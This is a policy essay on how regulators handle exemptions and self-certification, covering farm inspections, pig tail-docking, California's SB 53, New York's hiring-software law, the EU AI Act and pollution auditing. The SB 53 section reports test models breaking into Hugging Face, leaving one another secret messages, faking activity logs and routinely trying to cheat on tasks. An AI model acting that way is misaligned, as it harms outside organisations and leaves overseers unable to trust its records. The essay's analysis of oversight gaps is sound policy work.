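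Targeting inspections at suspicious tracts, instead of choosing tracts at random, makes it harder to tell how common violations are. A random sample finds few violations, but officials can use it to estimate the overall rate. When inspectors concentrate on suspicious tracts, they may find more violations even if farmers behave exactly as before. A regulator that wants both enforcement and a reliable compliance rate should keep part of the sample random and report the results from that part separately.

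One of GAO's recommendations was still open in January 2025. GAO wanted the department to make conservation staff consistently report potential violations they notice, including on farm visits made for other reasons. The service replied that it might lack the legal authority and that such reports would damage its relationship with farmers. GAO disagreed about the legal authority. The concern about trust is reasonable, because farmers who fear being reported may stop asking for advice. But scheduled checks cover only 1 percent of tracts a year, so ignoring what staff see on other visits wastes a lot of information.

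### The exception for docking pigs' tails

No official needs to approve each use of a carve-out, so the limits on its use depend more on its wording. Pigs in bare or crowded pens often bite one another's tails, and to prevent this, many farmers cut off part of the tail, a practice known as docking. The EU has banned routine docking since the 1990s. Its 2008 directive on pig welfare allows docking only where there is evidence of injuries to pigs' tails or ears, and only after the farmer has tried other measures to prevent biting, taking into account the pigs' surroundings and stocking density.

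Farmers came to use this seemingly narrow exception routinely. The European Food Safety Authority estimated in 2007 that farmers docked the tails of more than 90 percent of the EU's pigs. The rate stayed above 90 percent for years afterwards in large producers such as Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. It was close to zero in Sweden and Finland, where national law does not allow farmers to dock tails as a precaution.

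The farms that most need to change can most easily show a need to dock, and more inspections alone wouldn't fix this flaw in the exception. Farmers dock piglets in their first days of life, but biting usually starts weeks or months later, often on another farm, so the evidence of biting has to come from earlier pigs. A farmer who keeps pigs in poor conditions will have plenty of it. The duty to try other measures first is supposed to prevent farmers from using poor conditions to justify docking, but it has little effect unless an inspector asks what the farmer tried and whether it was a serious attempt.

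Sweden and Finland show that commercial farms can raise pigs with whole tails, but that doesn't mean other countries could remove the exception immediately without changing anything else. Swedish farmers, for example, must also give their pigs more space than the EU minimum and straw or similar material to root in. Banning docking while farmers still keep pigs in bare pens might lead to more bitten tails.

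### The incidents that SB 53 leaves out

California's legislators had to define which AI incidents are serious enough to report to the state. SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", and the definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
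- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The act defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

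In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the break-in as the first known autonomous cyber incident by AI systems that were not yet publicly available. According to Mission Local, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The incident fairly clearly falls outside the first three categories. The models attacked another company, but nobody stole or altered the models' weights in a way that caused an injury. OpenAI had plainly lost control of the models, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury. The damage was also far short of a catastrophe.

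The deception category is harder to dismiss. The research organisation METR found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports. The act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reads the act as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but a state lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure how well the models could hack. The lawyer would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute.

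Until 5 September 2025, the draft bill required developers to report the theft or unauthorised modification of a model's weights if this could lead to safety risks, even if nobody had been hurt. The San Francisco Public Press traced the injury requirement to an amendment made that day. The older wording probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident either, because the models carried out the break-in and were not stolen. New York's bill, as it stood at the time, would have fitted the incident much better because it covered models that escaped or acted without a user's request, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

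SB 53 is meant to warn officials of dangers before they become disasters. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, called its transparency rules "evidence-generating policy". Where disasters are rare, most of the evidence has to come from events in which something went badly wrong but nobody was hurt. The definition's injury requirement, which would make sense in a law that compensates victims, excludes most of those events.

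The state has a fair reason to limit what must be reported. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". METR, quoted by LawAI, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a few officials could learn little from thousands of reports of such attempts. But the legislators could have exempted tests only as long as their effects stayed within the developer's own systems, so that a test that harmed an outsider would still be reportable.

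When companies have no duty to report incidents, the public depends on what they choose to disclose. OpenAI announced the July break-in itself, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. But Mission Local mentions a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May incident, involving a German website, that the company had not disclosed.

### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after the governor signed it. OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted the act to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls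 for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a developer's own security.

The request addressed the right gap because it covered models before release and did not depend on anyone being injured. But the published request was for monitoring and did not clearly include a duty to report the findings to the state. A developer could have detected a break-in and kept it private unless the legislature also changed the definition of a reportable incident.

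Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that if the rules eventually applied to smaller competitors, the extra staff and technology needed to comply could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He added that the protections might still be necessary. A size threshold could remove much of this conflict by applying the new duty first to the companies that can afford it.

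The proposal seems to have come too late. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post, and The Next Web had already reported doubts that the company could get its changes passed in time. Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026) lists bills on workplace surveillance, chatbots and digital replicas among the session's main results. In November, Ziosi still said California needed to ensure sufficient reporting of serious incidents.

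Newsom's office answered criticism of the act by saying that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but that is only partly true here. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The act doesn't require the department to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident, so the definition that failed in July could remain in place even after a careful review.

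### Keeping exemptions narrow

Removing all exemptions would create other problems. In 2017 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that officials in the northern plains had inconsistently decided which land counted as wetland. If specialists disagree, some farmers will make honest mistakes, and taking away all their federal support would be excessive. An inspector who thinks so too may avoid recording the violation. A waiver lets the inspector record it without ruining the farmer.

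Size thresholds spare small firms the fixed costs of compliance, as OpenAI argued to California Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025 while seeking fewer state requirements. They also let a small regulatory office concentrate on a few developers.

Time limits keep temporary exemptions from becoming permanent. When the conservation service grants a waiver for hardship, bad weather or a minor violation, the farmer keeps receiving benefits for 12 months and must correct the problem in that time. But the service found in its own review that staff had failed to recheck 31 percent of the tracts that received waivers in 2002. It then added an automatic flag to its computer system, a modest change that made the deadline harder to forget.

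Written reasons make it possible to compare decisions, but they are useful only if someone can test them. SB 53 requires developers to justify their redactions and keep the full text for five years, but according to the San Francisco Public Press, it gives the government no authority to review what developers have removed. New York's bill at the time would have let state officials see most redacted passages.

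Publishing exemption decisions helps outsiders notice patterns that aren't visible in any single decision. In 2000, one state accounted for 30 of the 50 good-faith waivers in the conservation service's national data, and the service didn't know this until GAO looked. A yearly table of waivers by state would have made it obvious. Under SB 53, incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. Some secrecy is necessary when a report describes a security flaw. But the law covers so few developers that a summary may have to leave out what happened in an incident to avoid revealing who reported it.

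The burden of proof should fall on the firm that wants the exemption, because it has the facts. The farm rules sometimes do the reverse, for example by granting requests automatically when officials don't answer in time. California's SB 53 is a better example. Once the state approves a federal reporting rule as at least equivalent to its own, a developer may follow that rule instead if it first declares that it intends to. Breaking the federal rule then violates the California act, and the state must withdraw the option if the federal rule no longer meets the standard.

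For incidents, though, a developer can decide privately that an event falls outside the definition, and the state may never learn that the question came up. The legislature could require developers to submit a short confidential explanation whenever they conclude that they need not report a model's unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to tell officials about the Hugging Face break-in whether or not it met the definition, and officials could have challenged the company's reading of the act.

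## Letting firms certify their own compliance

An AI developer certifies its own exemption when it decides that an incident falls outside SB 53 and tells nobody. Firms also certify their own compliance with rules, and some report violations they say they have corrected. Regulators can disprove some of these declarations much more easily than others.

| Declaration | What would disprove it | Record it leaves |
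|---|---|---|
| "I comply" | An observation or document that contradicts a specific statement | A signed form |
| "I am exempt" | Facts about the firm that bring it under the rule | Often none |
| "I violated and have corrected it" | Signs that the problem continues or was worse than the firm admitted | A dated admission |

How easily an inspector can disprove a firm's certification depends on its wording. An inspector can measure a dairy farmer's tank to check his claim that it holds six months of slurry, but to check his claim that he followed his manure plan all year, the inspector has to work out what he did in January.

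A firm rarely gains by inventing a violation, so a regulator can usually believe a firm that admits to breaking a rule. But the firm's claim to have fixed the problem needs the same evidence as any other claim of compliance.

A claim of exemption is the hardest claim to check. The firm usually holds the relevant facts, and a firm that considers itself exempt often files nothing. The regulator then has no statement to test and no list of the firms relying on the exemption. It cannot tell from outside whether a firm is exempt, has misread the law or is ignoring it. The American farm form avoids part of this problem by requiring farmers who fall outside the rules to tick a box and sign.

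### Factories that reported their own violations

Some of the most favourable evidence on self-certification comes from firms that disclosed their own violations. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a firm that finds a violation has 21 days to disclose it and normally 60 to correct it. Firms that comply can receive a reduced penalty, except for repeated violations or those that caused serious harm. To earn the full reduction, a firm must also have a system for auditing itself, so disclosing a violation implies a commitment to keep looking for others.

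Toffel and Short (2008) tested whether factories kept that commitment in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had not. Each match had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions as its counterpart in each of the previous two years. They then counted accidental toxic releases, such as those from ruptured tanks, at the facilities that had to report toxic releases.

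After disclosure, accidental releases fell by 20 percent relative to the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. They fell by 23 percent among facilities with no recent violations or enforcement actions and by 7 percent among those with a worse record, though the 7 percent drop could easily have been chance.

The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the study is better evidence that self-policing accompanies improvement at well-run factories than that it achieves nothing at badly run ones. The factories also chose to disclose, so the policy may have caused only part of the improvement. A new manager who cared about safety, for example, might have both disclosed old violations and replaced the leaking tanks.

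The factories also self-reported their releases, which could bias the result in either direction. For example, a factory that has started looking for problems might record spills it used to miss, which would hide some of the improvement.

Regulators inspected the disclosing facilities 17 percent less often afterwards. The whole reduction seems to have been at facilities with clean records, which were also the ones that improved. Toffel and Short concluded that regulators can use disclosures to help decide where to inspect less, provided they also consider each firm's history.

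### Dry cleaners in Massachusetts

Massachusetts went further and made self-certification the main way of regulating several kinds of small business. These included dry cleaners, which use perchloroethylene, a toxic solvent that can leak into air and water. The state's Environmental Results Program replaced individual permits with common standards and a yearly certificate. According to EPA's *Massachusetts DEP XL Project* (2001), the state believed that small businesses often broke the rules because they didn't know or understand them.

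NEWMOA's *Environmental Results Program* (2012), a fact sheet from an association of northeastern waste officials, outlines the cycle that states follow. With the follow-up inspections, it works like this:

1. Officials list every business in the trade and work out how many they need to inspect for a valid sample.
2. They inspect a random sample, using the same checklist everywhere, to find out how well the trade complies before the programme begins.
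3. They explain the rules to owners in plain language and write a self-audit checklist that matches the explanation.
4. Each owner inspects the business, answers the questions and signs a certificate.
5. Officials inspect another random sample.

The last step allows two comparisons, which the EPA described in its account of the Massachusetts programme. Comparing the new inspections with the earlier ones shows whether conduct has changed, and comparing them with the same businesses' certificates shows whether owners answered accurately. If inspectors find 50 percent of shops checking for leaks before the programme and 70 percent afterwards, but 90 percent claim to do so on their certificates, then the share of shops that check has risen by 20 points and at least 20 percent of shops have made a false claim.

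The form is demanding. The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *Dry Cleaner Compliance Certification* (2015) is 12 pages long, while the American farm form is two. The department's *Dry Cleaners Environmental Certification Workbook* (2016) even includes the inspector's checklist. Giving firms the checklist in advance makes sense because the state wants every shop to do what is on it.

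According to NEWMOA's *Dry Cleaner Environmental Results Program* (2014), a dry-cleaning shop owner who can't truthfully answer yes to a question on the compliance certificate files a "return to compliance plan". The plan gives owners an alternative to lying or not filing, and officials learn from it which shops need help.

MassDEP (2012) reported statistically significant initial improvement in every kind of business except those with underground storage tanks, and said that businesses maintained their performance in later years. Ninety-nine percent of photo processors, dry cleaners and dentists had the proper equipment, but only 66 percent of dry cleaners routinely checked for leaks, up from 33 percent in 1997. Equipment is easier to certify reliably than a routine practice because an inspector can see it during a visit.

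Pollution fell as well. Between 1998 and 2014, the average dry cleaner's use of perchloroethylene fell from 152 gallons to 55, and its hazardous waste from 1,213 pounds to 493, according to NEWMOA. These reductions are large, but the figures have no comparison group. The number of dry cleaners also fell from 662 to 352, so some of the dirtiest may have closed. Others would probably have bought cleaner machines without the programme. The inspection results are better evidence for the programme because they measure the conduct it asked for, though they also compare only before and after.

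Michigan tried a similar programme from 2006 to 2008, with weaker results. According to MDEQ's *2004 Dry Cleaner ERP Final Report*, dry cleaners complied significantly better with several rules on waste and wastewater, but hardly any better with the rules on air pollution. Certification was voluntary there, which may have limited the programme's effect.

Random samples can also miss small improvements. *Michigan Environmental Results Program Statistical Analysis* (Krop, 2009) compared 262 shops inspected before certification with 272 inspected afterwards. If about half of all shops followed a rule, chance alone could produce a difference of 8 percentage points between samples of that size. A regulator with fewer inspectors could detect only very large changes.

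### Maize growers and their refuges

American maize growers had a stronger reason to misreport than dry cleaners did. Since 1996 many have planted Bt maize, which contains a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to certain insects. If a region grew only Bt maize, the few insects able to survive on it would breed with one another, and the resistant population would grow.

The EPA required growers to plant a refuge of ordinary maize near the Bt crop to slow the development of resistance in insects. In most of the Midwest, growers of early Bt varieties had to plant 20 percent of their maize as refuge. Insects from the refuge mate with the resistant survivors, and if resistance is recessive, most of the offspring can't survive on Bt maize. The grower alone bears the loss from insect damage in the refuge, while neighbours share the benefit of slower resistance.

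The EPA made the seed companies responsible for enforcing the rule, which they wrote into their contracts with growers. The companies also surveyed growers and visited farms. In 2009 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, published the survey results. In the first half of the decade, about nine in ten growers said they planted a large enough refuge, but only about three in four said so in 2008. The surveys were anonymous, so growers had little reason to hide a violation, and signed certificates might well have shown higher compliance.

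Farm visits in 2011 found problems on about 40 percent of the farms inspected, up from about 15 percent the year before. These figures can't be compared directly with the surveys because the companies had started to concentrate on growers who had bought too little ordinary seed. The visits do show how useful an independent record can be, since sales records may show that a grower who claims to have planted a refuge never bought enough ordinary seed for one.

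Resistance appeared in the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots. In 2011 Aaron Gassmann and colleagues at Iowa State University reported that rootworms from badly damaged Iowa fields survived unusually well on one kind of Bt maize, which growers had planted in those fields for at least three years in a row. Researchers later found resistant rootworms in other states.

Missing refuges probably sped up resistance, but they weren't the only cause. Bt maize kills a smaller share of rootworms than of European corn borers, the caterpillars it was first designed to control, so partly resistant rootworms can survive even near a proper refuge. The corn borer remained susceptible across the Midwest for more than 20 years under similar rules. Poor compliance therefore did the most damage where the rule already had little margin for error.

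Seed companies later began selling Midwestern growers bags of Bt seed already mixed with ordinary seed. Farmers who use these bags plant a refuge automatically and have nothing to certify.

### Hiring software in New York City

Dry cleaners and maize growers knew that the rules applied to them, but New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. The law covers some of the software that employers use to score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

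Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and each of two interviews 30 percent, the law covers the tool. The employer can take the same software outside the law by reducing the score to 30 percent and raising one interview to 40 percent, as long as the score never overrules the other criteria. An applicant would have no way of knowing about the change.

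ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes an adviser who said that several employers had put aside their audits after the city settled the law's definition of covered tools in April 2023. The employers said people were sufficiently involved in their decisions, which may have been true, but they didn't have to prove it to anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers' websites, looking for audits and notices that a determined applicant could find. The final count was 18 employers with audits and 13 with notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

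Outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer has violated the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The 95 percent figure is therefore not a violation rate. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, or might use it in a way that the law doesn't cover. It might not have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have kept a completed audit private. The students could also have missed an audit that was hard to find on a website, and some employers send their notices to applicants directly.

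The compliance rate is unknown because there is no count of how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. The 18 published audits would mean 90 percent compliance if 20 employers used one, but 9 percent if 200 did. Those rates also assume that the law required all 18 audits, and an employer may publish one to be safe when the law doesn't apply. One employer did so while stating that its tool wasn't covered.

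Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. That could be a real change in conduct, but it wouldn't show up in a count of published audits.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, fall below it.

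One explanation is that employers with bad results don't publish them. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid biased tools, but a published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant sue under other laws. If the city counts one violation a day, an employer could owe at most $547,500 for a year of violations, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though the employer might have stopped using the tool.

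The study covered employers that hire Cornell students, mostly for professional jobs, only a few months after the law took effect. The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, DLA Piper reports. The auditors hadn't fully investigated these potential violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

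The choice of companies matters even more. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published an audit. The city was checking employers that had, in effect, admitted the law might apply to them. An employer that wrongly considered itself exempt could avoid this review by publishing nothing.

The city relied on complaints to find everyone else. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But applicants seldom know how an employer weighs a score, and the complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

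Mayuga also said that her department had no expertise in AI and had received no new money for the law. The city's technology office could have helped, but the department didn't consistently consult it on whether a tool was covered, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, the two steps most likely to expose false claims of exemption.

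By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a research division of 36 people, and the mayor planned to add 71 posts, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The new staff should be able to judge a hiring tool better than their predecessors could, but they still have no list of employers that have declared themselves exempt.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

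The European Union's AI Act also lets companies decide whether its strictest rules apply, but it makes many of them record the decision. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These systems include those intended for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the developer, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements.

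For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, and no outsider has to approve the result. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

The Act sets a stricter rule for biometric systems, such as those that recognise emotions from faces. Their providers can use the internal procedure to certify their own compliance only if they have applied official European standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor approved by national authorities.

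Those standards were still incomplete when Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried self-certification on an emotion recognition system from an art installation (*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). They used a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The original system lacked the data on race and age needed to test whether it was fair. They rebuilt it with better data, made it more accurate, and corrected problems they found only by testing it. The improved system met the questionnaire's criteria for reliability and fairness.

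The trial suggests that careful self-assessment can lead to real improvements. But the researchers covered only two of the questionnaire's six topics, and had no product to sell or deadline to meet. A company that would lose money by delaying a release has more reason to read an ambiguous result favourably. Autischer and colleagues warn that such a questionnaire can't replace the official standards.

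Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that the Act doesn't put a number on acceptable risk, so a provider has no fixed limit to test against. Two honest providers with equally accurate systems could reach opposite conclusions, and a regulator would struggle to show that either was wrong.

A provider whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid the high-risk requirements by determining that the system poses no significant risk. The Act allows this for systems that do a narrow procedural task, for instance, or that prepare material for a person to assess. Software that sorts job applications by date would probably qualify, but software that profiles each applicant can't, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's view that industry lobbying made this exemption too broad.

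The Act originally required providers to register such systems in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The EU's data protection authorities objected that the change would weaken accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The European Parliament and the member states' governments restored the duty. According to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law still requires providers to register these systems, though with less information than before, and to document their reasoning before selling them.

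The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the current dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those on the list of sensitive uses.
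- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems embedded in products.

There is no record yet of how often providers claim the exemption, or how often they claim it wrongly. Both will depend largely on the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Registration gives European regulators a list of exemption claims to sample from, which New York's regulators lack. But a provider that concludes its system isn't on the list of sensitive uses at all doesn't have to register anything.

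### What a usable certificate contains

A certificate is useful when a false one would be easy to recognise, so its statements have to be specific. A farmer could replace "I followed my manure plan" with "I spread no manure between 1 December and 1 March, except on these dates", followed by the dates and the reasons. An inspector could check this against weather records or a neighbour's photograph. The farmer would also find it harder to persuade himself that he had more or less complied.

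Specific questions take more work to write and to answer, and a long form could overwhelm a small firm. Massachusetts wrote a separate form and workbook for each trade, so that a dry cleaner didn't have to read questions meant for a dentist. A regulator that covers very different firms can't do this as easily, and may have to let each firm propose statements drawn from its own plan and then reject vague ones.

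The firm also has to keep the evidence behind each answer. For the farmer, this might be receipts, soil tests and a dated log of each application. For an AI system, it should include the test results as well as the description of the tests, since the emotion recognition trial found faults that a review of documents alone could have missed. The firm should keep its records for at least as long as the usual gap between inspections. If an inspector visits every five years and the firm may destroy its records after two, the inspector will be unable to check most of the certificates.

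Some of the evidence of compliance should come from people with no stake in the result, as the data on maize growers' seed purchases did. A firm can fill in its own log the night before an inspection, but it can't change a supplier's records as easily.

A named person with access to the facts and the authority to correct problems should sign the certification. A junior compliance officer who sees only the paperwork can honestly certify something false. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" protects people from punishment for innocent mistakes, but it also rewards those who avoid learning about problems. *Null Compliance* discusses this kind of deliberate ignorance as a reason some employers may prefer not to audit their hiring tools. One remedy is to require signatories to state what they checked and when.

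A self-certification form should let a firm admit that it doesn't yet comply, as the Massachusetts form does. It should also require the firm to state how and by when it will fix the fault, so that officials can check later.

Firms that claim an exemption should have to register the claim. In a short entry, they could name the exemption, give the facts that justify it and identify who made the decision. In New York, an employer would name its software, state how much weight it gives the software's score and explain why the law doesn't apply. The city could then count the exemptions, inspect a random sample and notice when two employers describe the same product in incompatible ways.

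The duty to register has to depend on a simpler fact than whether an employer is exempt. If New York required entries only from employers whose tools "substantially assist" a decision, employers who thought theirs didn't would again file nothing. The city could instead require an entry from every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants. The register would then include many harmless uses, so the form would have to be short. But an employer that used such software and filed nothing would have broken a clear rule, whether or not its tool needed an audit.

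## Checking the certificates and penalising violations

A firm can sign a false certificate no matter how specific the wording is. An experiment by Norway's environmental protection agency shows how much a regulator can miss if it relies on what firms report.

### What Norwegian importers left out

In 2007 the agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys, electronics and building products. It knew of about 2,000 firms that imported such goods from Asia and had hardly checked any before. By the end of 2010 it had completed 534 audits, choosing firms at random within groups of similar type and risk. In 420 of these the firm filled in a form and posted it back, and in the other 114 an official visited the firm and filled in the same form.

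Because chance decided which firms got a visit, violations should have been about equally common in both groups. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports that officials found at least one violation in 54 percent of the visits but in only 30 percent of the self-audits. The self-audits therefore exposed 44 percent fewer violators than visits did. (Telle puts the shortfall at 80 percent, but that is how many more violators the visits found.)

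Some importers may have left out violations without lying, because they didn't know what their products contained or what the rules required. The agency also didn't record how serious each violation was, so the unreported ones could have been mostly trivial. Thirty percent of firms did give answers that exposed a violation. A firm could do this without realising it, because the questions were about facts, such as the contents of products and the handling of waste, and an official then decided whether the answers amounted to a violation.

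A regulator that has measured the gap between the number of violators found through forms and through visits can correct for it. If 300 of 1,000 firms reveal a violation on the form, and visits find 1.8 times as many violators as forms do, the true number is probably at least 540.

Audits also seem to have changed how firms behaved later. Among firms the agency had not audited the year before, 41 percent had a violation, compared with 26 percent of those it had. The drop was 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. Most audits in the experiment were self-audits, so some firms may have learned to give better answers without selling safer products.

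The agency also sent a random group of firms a letter announcing that it would audit more importers and might report serious violations to the police. The letter had no measurable benefit. Officials later found violations at 41 percent of the firms that received it and 33 percent of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Telle explains this by the agency's usual practice of responding to a violation with a warning and punishing only firms that then fail to cooperate. A firm that expects a second chance can safely put off fixing a problem until an inspector finds it. In the inequality for predicting what a firm will do, the chance of a waiver is close to 1 for a first violation, so a higher chance of inspection hardly changes the expected penalty. Firms might also have ignored the letter or doubted that the agency meant it.

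### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Inspectors are expensive, and Telle suggests that regulators could instead require firms to have a third party approve their self-audits. But firms usually choose and pay their auditors, which weakens this solution. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested an arrangement in which firms did neither.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send their report to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

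Hardly anyone, including the regulator, trusted the audit results. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for a random half of 473 factories over two years. Independent engineering colleges rechecked some of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

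| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

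Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors reported that 73 percent of factories were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent actually were. A reading in that range allowed a factory to pass without looking suspiciously clean.

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the change. Auditors in the reformed system still made some false reports, placing 39 percent of factories just below the limit for particles when the true share was 14 percent.

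Pollution was also lower under the reform. About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of factories and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and a few extremely dirty factories accounted for much of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

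After the reform, the dirtiest factories cleaned up considerably but stayed above the legal limits. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance, so a count of compliant factories would have suggested that the reform had failed. The dirtiest factories probably cleaned up because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, and a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

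Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but two findings offer clues. Auditors in the reformed system reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as their pay began to depend on accuracy, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at factories outside the reform.

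The changes probably worked only because they were made together. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors known for leniency would have attracted business even with some rechecking. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old fee, honest auditors would have lost money.

The reform didn't solve the problem of factories that file no audit. About 30 percent of factories in both groups filed none in the first year, and factories that don't file usually claim that the law doesn't apply to them. Better auditors can't help if a firm is never audited, so a scheme that relies on them also needs a way to check claims of exemption. A government that copied the reform would also have to fund the pool, which the researchers had paid for with money they raised. A charge on every factory would work, as long as the factory couldn't withhold it from an auditor it disliked.

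### Why doubling inspections did little

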